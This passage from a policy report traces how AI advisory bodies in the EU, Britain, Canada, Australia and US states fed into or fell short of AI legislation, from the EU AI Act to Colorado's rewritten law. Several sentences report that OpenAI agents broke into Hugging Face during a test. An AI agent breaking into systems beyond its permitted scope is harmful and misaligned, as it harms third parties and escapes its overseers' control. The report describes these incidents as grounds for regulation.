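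The group had a shorter route to legislation than an American task force because it advised the Commission, which also wrote the bill. Normally only the Commission can propose EU laws. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists helping to prepare legislative proposals among the group's tasks. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must still approve a proposal, and both can amend it.

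### Members and documents

The Commission chose the members from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Google, IBM and Airbus. Including trade associations, the total was 26, half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former Nokia executive who sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

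The Commission originally planned for fewer companies and more civil society groups, according to internal documents described in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). The European Trade Union Confederation joined the group only when one of its member unions gave up a seat. At least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Two academics with such ties, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, told EUobserver that the money had not affected their advice. Outsiders can't check whether members declared conflicts, because the Commission refused to release the declarations. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a member who headed the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, defended the group as "very diverse" in the association's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019).

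The group's best-known work is its ethics guidelines of April 2019. A draft had drawn more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Systems should stay under human oversight, work safely and reliably, protect privacy and handle data well, be transparent, treat people fairly, benefit society and the environment, and have someone accountable for them. The guidelines include practical details, such as having a fallback plan in case something goes wrong and making sure people know when they are dealing with a machine.

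The group's policy and investment recommendations followed in June 2019. The European Commission counts 33 of them, while ALLAI, an organisation whose founders sat on the group, counts over 100 in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Any adoption rate would therefore depend heavily on which count is used. The group called for a ban on mass scoring of citizens. It also recommended a "mandatory self-identification" system, which would require operators to disclose that an AI system is not human, according to JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019).

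Critics found much of the rest weak. Boing Boing complained in *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) that many items only proposed "further study". The digital rights group Access Now had a seat on the expert group but objected in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as possible, as soon as possible.

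In July 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for companies, after a trial with more than 350 organisations. It also published advice for three sectors. When its mandate ended that month, its work had reached only level 1.

### The deleted red lines

The group had asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held several workshops. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

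The final guidelines included none of these as red lines. Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives threatened to walk out if the word stayed in. The guidelines instead discuss "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, named Bonefeld-Dahl as one of those who pushed for the deletion. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

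This account comes mostly from the members who lost the argument, but Metzinger was already making the complaint before the guidelines came out. In his slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019 (Metzinger, 2019, in *AI at the service of society*), he wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry had dominated the text. He nevertheless thought the guidelines were the best document of their kind in the world.

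Metzinger's broader charge was "ethics washing". He argued that industry encourages debates about ethics "to buy time", a remark Haggstrom (2019) quotes with approval. The group's timetable lends this some support. In November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of legislation because members feared the guidelines would be late, and Klöver and Fanta point out that the delay suited companies that wanted no new rules.

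Most of the red lines eventually returned in the AI Act, though. The Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of real-time facial recognition in public places. It also requires chatbots to tell users that they are AI. Only the red line on weapons is missing entirely, because the Act does not cover military AI. Industry members had kept an absolute ban out of a voluntary document, but they did not keep these bans out of the law. The group's own June 2019 recommendations had revived two of the four red lines. The group can't take all the credit for the scoring ban, since Parliament and more than 60 campaign groups had also asked for one.

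A second deletion matters more for frontier AI. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. This time academics objected. Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave if the section stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta. The group reduced it to a footnote, which reports that many members considered such risks "unrealistic".

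### From seven requirements to the Act

The Commission published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020. Many of the experts were disappointed, and two of them complained that the Commission had not listened to its group, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The Commission then considered a voluntary "trustworthy AI" label based on the requirements, which most companies would have been free to ignore. In April 2021 it proposed a binding law instead.

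By EUobserver's count, that proposal used five of the seven requirements. The Commission left out environmental and social well-being, explaining in a footnote that it was "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise". It also left out privacy as a separate requirement because EU data protection law already covered it. Öko-Institut's *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act* welcomed Parliament's attempt to restore social and environmental well-being, but the final Act leaves the subject mainly to voluntary codes.

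| Requirement in 2019 | Main articles of the Act | What the law dropped or softened |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Covers high-risk systems only |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Covers high-risk systems only |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Keeps rules on data quality; leaves privacy to existing law |
| Transparency | 13, 50 | Full duties for high-risk systems; simple disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes |
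| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | Mostly becomes a duty to check data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Becomes voluntary |
| Accountability | 11, 12, 17 | Becomes documentation, logs and quality management; leaves most redress to other laws |

The biggest change was in scope. The guidelines applied to all AI, whereas the Act reserves its heavier duties for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Mantelero (2025) criticises this approach because it does not put principles written for AI at the centre of the law. The Act's preamble recalls the group's seven principles but describes them as non-binding. Still, a narrower duty backed by a fine may protect people better than a general principle that nobody enforces.

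Some EU law on AI was likely even without the expert group, because Parliament had called for legislation on robotics in 2017, before the group existed. The group's influence shows more clearly in the law's content, since the Commission derived its requirements for high-risk systems directly from the group's guidelines. That is stronger evidence of influence than the praise for experts in the findings of California's SB 53.

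The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For AI in general, the group's time to law was therefore 72 months, and the outcome is level 3.

### Where the frontier duties came from

The 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. That worked for a tool that screens job applicants, but much less well for a model that can also write software and answer questions about chemistry. Member states and Parliament added duties on general-purpose models during negotiations in 2022 and 2023, at least a year after the expert group had finished its work.

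In spring 2023 Parliament moved to regulate foundation models. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* links this to fears that biases in a few widely used models would spread to everything built on them, and to the small number of companies that could afford to train one. That autumn France, Germany and Italy argued instead for self-regulation through codes of conduct, which would have kept the outcome for frontier models at level 1. The final text made the duties binding.

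The Act sets two tiers of duties for these models. Commission guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Its provider must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission press release reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Loss of control is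 close to the danger that the expert group had relegated to a footnote.

These are level 4 duties, but they did not result from the group's advice. The frontier provisions took up none of its recommendations, so there is no time from recommendation to law to measure for frontier AI. The duties became law little more than a year after Parliament's move in spring 2023, in large part because negotiators could add them to a bill that the Commission had spent years preparing. A separate law on frontier models would probably have taken much longer.

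### Writing the code of practice

The Act states the duties for frontier AI in general terms and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants took part, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The code came out in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Google and OpenAI agreed to sign and Meta refused, as CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported.

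Campaigners repeated the complaint that Metzinger had made in 2019. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accused large technology companies of using their access to weaken the code, and quoted a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The companies had less to gain this time. In 2019 they could remove a red line entirely by deleting it from the guidelines, but even a very weak code would have left the duties in the Act unchanged.

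### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, to simplify it and reduce the burden on companies. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply, and postponed those rules by 16 months.

| Part of the Act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, including social scoring | Apply since February 2025 |
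| Ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Apply since August 2025, enforceable since August 2, 2026; models already on the market have until 2027 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
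| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

The postponement covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain every article in the earlier table except Article 50 and Article 95, which is voluntary. The disclosure rules in Article 50 are therefore the only provisions from the seven requirements that bind companies today. If the EU keeps to the new dates, the postponed articles will begin to apply nine and a half years after the Commission appointed the group. The outcome is still level 3 because the disclosure rules and the ban on social scoring are already enforceable.

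The European Commission has stronger powers over frontier developers. It says it can demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the market. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

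It is less certain whether the AI Office can check the answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July, OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, members of Parliament and researchers make the related point that the most demanding duties apply on the basis of what developers declare about their own models. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and how its models performed in tests.

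## Expert bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain has more people testing frontier models than the EU does, but they have no legal right of access to the models. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). That is more than twice the staff that the EU's evaluation unit had in August. Canada and Australia are closer to Britain than to the EU. Both proposed binding duties on companies but dropped them, and each has set up a safety institute.

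### From taskforce to testing institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and it became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Hogarth recruited machine learning researchers to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

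That November Sunak hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. At the summit, he turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. In a speech a week earlier, he had said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how the government could write sensible laws about something it did not yet fully understand.

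The companies' promise had no legal force. The Commons science committee found that by May 2024 the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. Ministers have since preferred discretion. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parliament therefore cannot check which companies are keeping their promise.

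Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. It no longer focused on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute's access to models still depends on goodwill because it has no statutory right to test them. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that the government had spent "the last few weeks" working with AI companies and the US government to retain access to the most powerful models before release. The effort succeeded, and the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

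The chair of the Commons business committee complained in a letter to the institute's director that the committee had asked in July 2026 to meet the institute and got no confirmation for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

### The promised AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation but did not list an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent statutory body.

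The bill did not appear. According to press reports in early 2025, ministers had delayed it partly to align with the new Trump administration, which opposed AI regulation. By that summer Kyle was planning a broader bill for the next session that would also deal with copyright, which artists and technology companies were already fighting over in Parliament. Widening the bill made it harder to finish. The manifesto pledge had concerned a few companies, and a short bill on model testing could have avoided the copyright dispute.

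The next session began in 2026, and a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, took office in July. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how he spread responsibility for technology policy across government in his first week. By October, ministers were struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

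Outside government, pressure for a law was growing. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release (MLex, 2026, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*). In a September letter to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). Ten days later a committee of both Houses called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator with what its chair, Alex Sobel, called "the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*).

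### The business committee's ten gaps

The most detailed advice came from the Commons business committee in November 2026. A select committee works for Parliament, so unlike a government taskforce it can publish conclusions ministers dislike. On October 13 the committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). Officials and the AI Security Institute appeared last. The committee published its report just five weeks later.

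The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but points out that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, or that action will follow when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

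The committee found ten gaps in the British framework. Four concern the period before release:

- The state has no statutory power to get access to a model.
- Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
- Controls on training, containment and a company's own internal use of a model are insufficient.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.

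Internal use matters because an AI agent can cause harm before its developer sells it to anyone. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

The government also has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and the safeguards for irreversible releases are too weak. The second gap applies mainly to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. A regulator could order a company to switch off a chatbot on its own servers, but it could not recall files that people had already downloaded.

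The remaining four gaps are wider. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. Developers do not have to report incidents, victims have inadequate routes to compensation, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The lack of a definition affects most of the other gaps, since an official who could stop a model would need to know when to do so.

The committee made recommendations on every gap and named five approaches that it thought might be necessary together:

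- targeted laws on known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are breached
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- an international convention on AI safety.

It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the five. It would make developers responsible for a result, so they could not meet it just by completing a list of tests. Regulators and courts would have a lot to settle, including how much prevention is enough.

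### The government's answer

Ministers normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a reply should come by mid-January 2027. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave his view much sooner, telling the BBC on December 6 that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law on its own, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. His main worry was that Britain might lose access to frontier models, most of which American companies make. He said Britain relies on sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, countered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

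There is some evidence on Reynolds's worry. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites these figures as a warning against regulation. But the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher than Britain's, even though the EU has binding duties on frontier developers and Britain has none. Some of that difference may be due to other European laws, such as privacy laws. However, Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a company might be more willing to leave it.

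Burnham takes the danger more seriously than Reynolds's answer might suggest. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree on four guardrails during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Two of them closely match gaps the committee identified: developers should report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Burnham is therefore seeking G20 agreement on some of what the committee asked him to enact in Britain. In the meantime he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing.

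The government may still gain some power over developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, health and water. On October 19 the government tabled an amendment on AI-enabled cyber risks, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, who opposes the amendment, reads it as a broad power over AI companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company used an AI model, for example, the developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing.

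If Smith is right, ministers could use the clause to impose much of what Reynolds says should not be a legal duty. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), but the bill had not become law by the end of the month. Even after it passes, a frontier developer's duties would depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write. Britain therefore remains at level 1.

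Britain also has a new AI Taskforce. According to Narayan's October statement, it works under Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister and is in charge of the government's wider AI programme.

### Canada: a bill, then a 30-day consultation

Canada tried to legislate much earlier. The government had set up an Advisory Council on AI in May 2019, with members from research and business, but its working groups dealt with public awareness and commercialising Canadian research. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) came from the industry department, whose minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill.

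AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. For the most serious offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, a company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. But the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics also objected that the department had not consulted the public before drafting the bill, and that the same minister would be responsible for both promoting and regulating the AI industry.

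Champagne responded in late 2023 with extensive amendments that listed types of high-impact system, including those used in hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose models. With the amendments, AIDA would have reached at least level 3. A Commons committee was still working through Bill C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on January 6, 2025. This ended the session, so the unfinished bill lapsed. An earlier study might have settled the definition of "high-impact" before the bill reached Parliament, but it would also have delayed a bill that ran out of time.

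The next government, under Mark Carney, did not revive AIDA. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said in June 2025 that the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit from AI. He also argued that it would be hard to make restrictions work while the United States and China had no interest in them.

In September 2025 Solomon appointed an AI Strategy Task Force of more than two dozen people and gave it a 30-day "sprint" in October. Its members covered eight themes, including research, adoption, investment and infrastructure, with safety and public trust combined into one theme. More than 11,000 members of the public sent in comments that same month. Civil society groups and academics protested in an open letter that the schedule was too short and that the task force leaned towards industry.

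The task force had one month, compared with 18 for New York City's. That was enough time to collect existing opinions, but hardly enough to test a model or draft a statute. The government had not asked for a statute, only for input to a national strategy.

By the end of 2025, the federal Parliament had passed nothing to replace AIDA. Developers could still sign a voluntary September 2023 code on generative AI, so Canada's federal outcome was level 1. Since January 2026, an Ontario law has required employers with 25 or more staff to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants. This is a level 3 duty, but it came from a provincial employment bill, and the federal council and task force had no role in it.

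### Australia: guardrails proposed and dropped

Australia went through the usual steps of study, proposal and consultation, but went no further. After a public consultation in 2023, the industry minister, Ed Husic, appointed a temporary AI Expert Group of 12 people in February 2024 to advise on rules for high-risk AI. The group included specialists in law, ethics and computer science, and had until the end of June to complete its work.

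In September 2024 Husic published a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails. Organisations that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have had to test it, keep records, allow human oversight, tell people when AI was making decisions about them and let them challenge the results. They would also have had to show that they complied. The proposal treated the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk because nobody could foresee all their uses, so it would have covered frontier developers. Husic offered three legal routes: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that changed them together, or passing a separate AI act.

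On the same day the government issued a voluntary standard with ten very similar guardrails, so that companies could start preparing. This was a sensible interim step, but the law never followed. Husic lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the government had reviewed existing laws for gaps. This gave ministers a reason to delay guardrails that another advisory body had helped to design.

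The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the ten guardrails. The government said Australia already had strong, largely technology-neutral laws, including consumer protection, privacy and discrimination law, which regulators could apply to AI and update where necessary. This is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, since discrimination law applies whether or not the employer used software, but less convincing for frontier models, because none of those laws requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

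The expert group's outcome is therefore level 1. From December 10, 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make significant decisions about people. This narrower duty is enforceable, but it came from a separate review of privacy law.

### How a study body gains expertise without creating a duty

| Country | Advised or proposed | Enacted | Level | Main reason given for not legislating |
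|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Statutory access to models, incident reporting and a power to stop deployment | No frontier AI law by early December 2026 | 1 | A national law could cost Britain access to frontier models |
| Canada | AIDA's duties for high-impact systems; later, ideas for a national strategy | No federal AI law by the end of 2025 | 1 | Too much stress on regulation could hold back the economy |
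| Australia | Ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Guardrails dropped in December 2025 | 1 | Existing laws already cover much of the ground |

All three governments found it easier to create an institute than to pass a law. A minister can hire researchers and buy computing power with an ordinary budget, but imposing a duty on companies requires a bill and a majority, and the companies usually oppose it. Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Australia announced its own a year later with A$29.9 million, a week before it dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails for AI.

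Developers have reasons to cooperate with such a body. They get expert testing that they might otherwise have to pay for, and they can cite that testing when someone proposes a law. According to Constantin, the British institute found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test within five hours, but such a finding does not legally oblige a developer to delay or change anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned in July of this gap between identifying a risk and preventing it.

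Over time, voluntary access can become an argument against legislation. British officials fear that the institute could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. The fear is plausible, since a company can withdraw voluntary access and still sell in Britain. A company that wanted to keep selling there would find it much harder to withdraw access required by statute. The risk of losing access is greatest between the announcement of such a law and its entry into force.

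The institute's expertise has still been useful to people who want a law. On November 30, at Burnham's request, it published a letter warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Few legislators could have reached that judgement on their own. If Parliament does create a regulator, it could draw on the experienced testers Britain already has, whereas the EU had to start building such a staff after passing its law.

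## State study bodies and general AI laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Texas, Virginia and Washington

American states have created many more AI study bodies than national governments have, so they provide more evidence of what advice leads to. Rubenstein (2024), who tracked state AI bills for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, found 35 bills proposing a task force or study in 2024. Governors had signed 8 of them (23%) by early September. They had signed only 2 of 20 bills (10%) on bias in automated decision systems, the programs that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Bills against deepfakes did best, with 34 of 111 signed (31%). States were therefore more likely to pass a proposed rule than a proposed study when the rule targeted conduct that few people would defend, but they rarely passed rules for ordinary business decisions.

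In 2025, states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills by late November, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Only 26 of the 136 put specific duties on private developers or deployers (businesses that use AI systems in their work). Fifteen of the 26 were narrow rules for deployers, such as Nebraska's ban on letting an algorithm alone deny health care as medically unnecessary. By the end of the year, states had enacted 144 of 1,208 bills, and 28 of those laws bound private companies, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

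*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) found that 33 of 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulated developers or deployers. Twelve states had passed such laws, while 22 had created task forces or committees on AI. Hayden must have used a stricter test than MultiState, which found almost as many binding laws in 2025 alone.

Industry had more reserved seats on the new bodies than the public did. The 8 study bills signed in 2024 created 129 positions and reserved 22 for industry, 13 for public interest groups and 2 for consumer representatives. Rubenstein worried that this would tilt the advice towards companies. It may have, but most seats went to academics, officials and experts whose affiliation the bills did not specify, so the figures don't show which side had more votes.

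These counts don't show whether a task force's advice led to a law. A state can appear in both columns because its task force recommended a law, or because its legislators like AI bills. Individual states give better evidence. Legislators in Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and Virginia proposed nearly the same law, requiring companies to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI. Some had worked together beforehand. Newsday (2024) reported that James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, had spent two years on the subject with legislators from other states. Only Colorado enacted the full version, which never took effect.

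### Colorado: a law first, then two years of revision

Colorado enacted a general AI law without waiting for a study. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 205 in May 2024. It gave developers and deployers a duty of care to reduce the risk of discrimination by algorithms. It also required deployers to document impact assessments and developers to publish reports on the risks of their products. These duties were to begin in February 2026. Polis signed the bill despite "reservations" and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

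In 2024, Colorado's legislature turned a facial recognition task force dating from 2022 into an Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force and directed it to recommend protections for consumers and workers. In its February 2025 report, the task force sorted the proposed changes by how much support they had. Members agreed on only a few fairly minor ones and remained firmly divided over whether to change the duty of care and which small businesses to exempt.

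Robert Rodriguez, the law's original sponsor, then introduced a 2025 bill that would have redefined algorithmic discrimination, exempted some technologies and ended the duty to notify the attorney general of foreseeable discrimination risks, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). The bill failed, and in a special session that August legislators could agree only to postpone the law until June 30, 2026. The first round of study and negotiation therefore left the law's duties unchanged.

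By spring 2026, x.AI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was also challenging the law in federal court. The Justice Department objected to a provision on diversity. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The legislature passed a replacement, Senate Bill 189, on May 9, after two years and three sessions of attempts, according to Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis signed it five days later.

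| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI | Automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision about a person |
| Discrimination | A duty of care to prevent it | No separate duty |
| Checks by the company | Risk management and impact assessments | Documentation and record-keeping |
| Rights of the person affected | Notice and a chance to appeal | Notice and human review |

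The largest loss is the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new act removes it. For example, an employer that uses software to screen job applicants must tell them about the software and keep records, and a rejected applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. But the state's AI law no longer requires the employer to check beforehand whether the software rejects qualified women more often than men. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, though an applicant who never sees the overall results may have trouble using it.

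The 2024 task force deserves little credit or blame for this outcome. The replacement went much further than the changes task force members had agreed on, and it followed a lawsuit and two years of pressure from the governor. The task force had identified where the two sides disagreed but had no means of resolving those disagreements.

The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless x.AI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). That date is more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original law. Colorado started negotiating over AI early, but neither act has protected its residents yet.

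### Connecticut: a sponsor who kept trying

Connecticut's first AI law, passed in 2023, applied only to the state government. It required a yearly inventory of the AI systems that agencies used. It also set up a working group, which had to recommend rules for private companies as well as the state, using the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a guide. Maroney, who had sponsored the law, chaired the group's first meeting that September.

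The working group issued its final report in February 2024. Its recommendations quickly reached the legislature without having to wait for a sponsor, because Maroney, who had led the study, was also writing Senate Bill 2. The bill included many of the recommendations, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview*. CBIA, the state's main business lobby, agreed in *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024), but noted that the bill left out some items on which the group had reached consensus.

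The Connecticut Senate passed the bill on a party-line vote in 2024, but the House let it die after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto. He worried that it would discourage innovation and leave the state out of step with others.

Maroney tried again in 2025 with another Senate Bill 2. To win Lamont over, senators weakened its requirements for annual impact assessments and for reducing algorithmic discrimination. They also removed provisions on general-purpose AI, according to CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025). The changes brought Republican votes but did not satisfy the governor. CT Mirror (2025) reported that his chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, called such a law "too early" and argued that a state with 1% of the American population should not be among the first to regulate AI. House Speaker Matt Ritter again declined to call a vote.

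Some AI rules passed that year in other bills. Senate Bill 1295 lets consumers opt out of automated systems that use their personal data to make significant decisions about housing, insurance, health care or jobs. Companies that collect sensitive data must also tell consumers if they use it to train large language models. These are level 3 duties, and they overlap with subjects the working group had studied. The group's influence on them is hard to establish, though, because legislators were amending an existing privacy law.

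The effort succeeded in 2026, when Senate Bill 5 passed the House by 131 to 17 and the Senate by 32 to 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). This time the governor's office, the attorney general and Maroney had written the bill together. Lamont said the state could no longer wait for the federal government to act, in a statement mostly about children and social media (Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026)).

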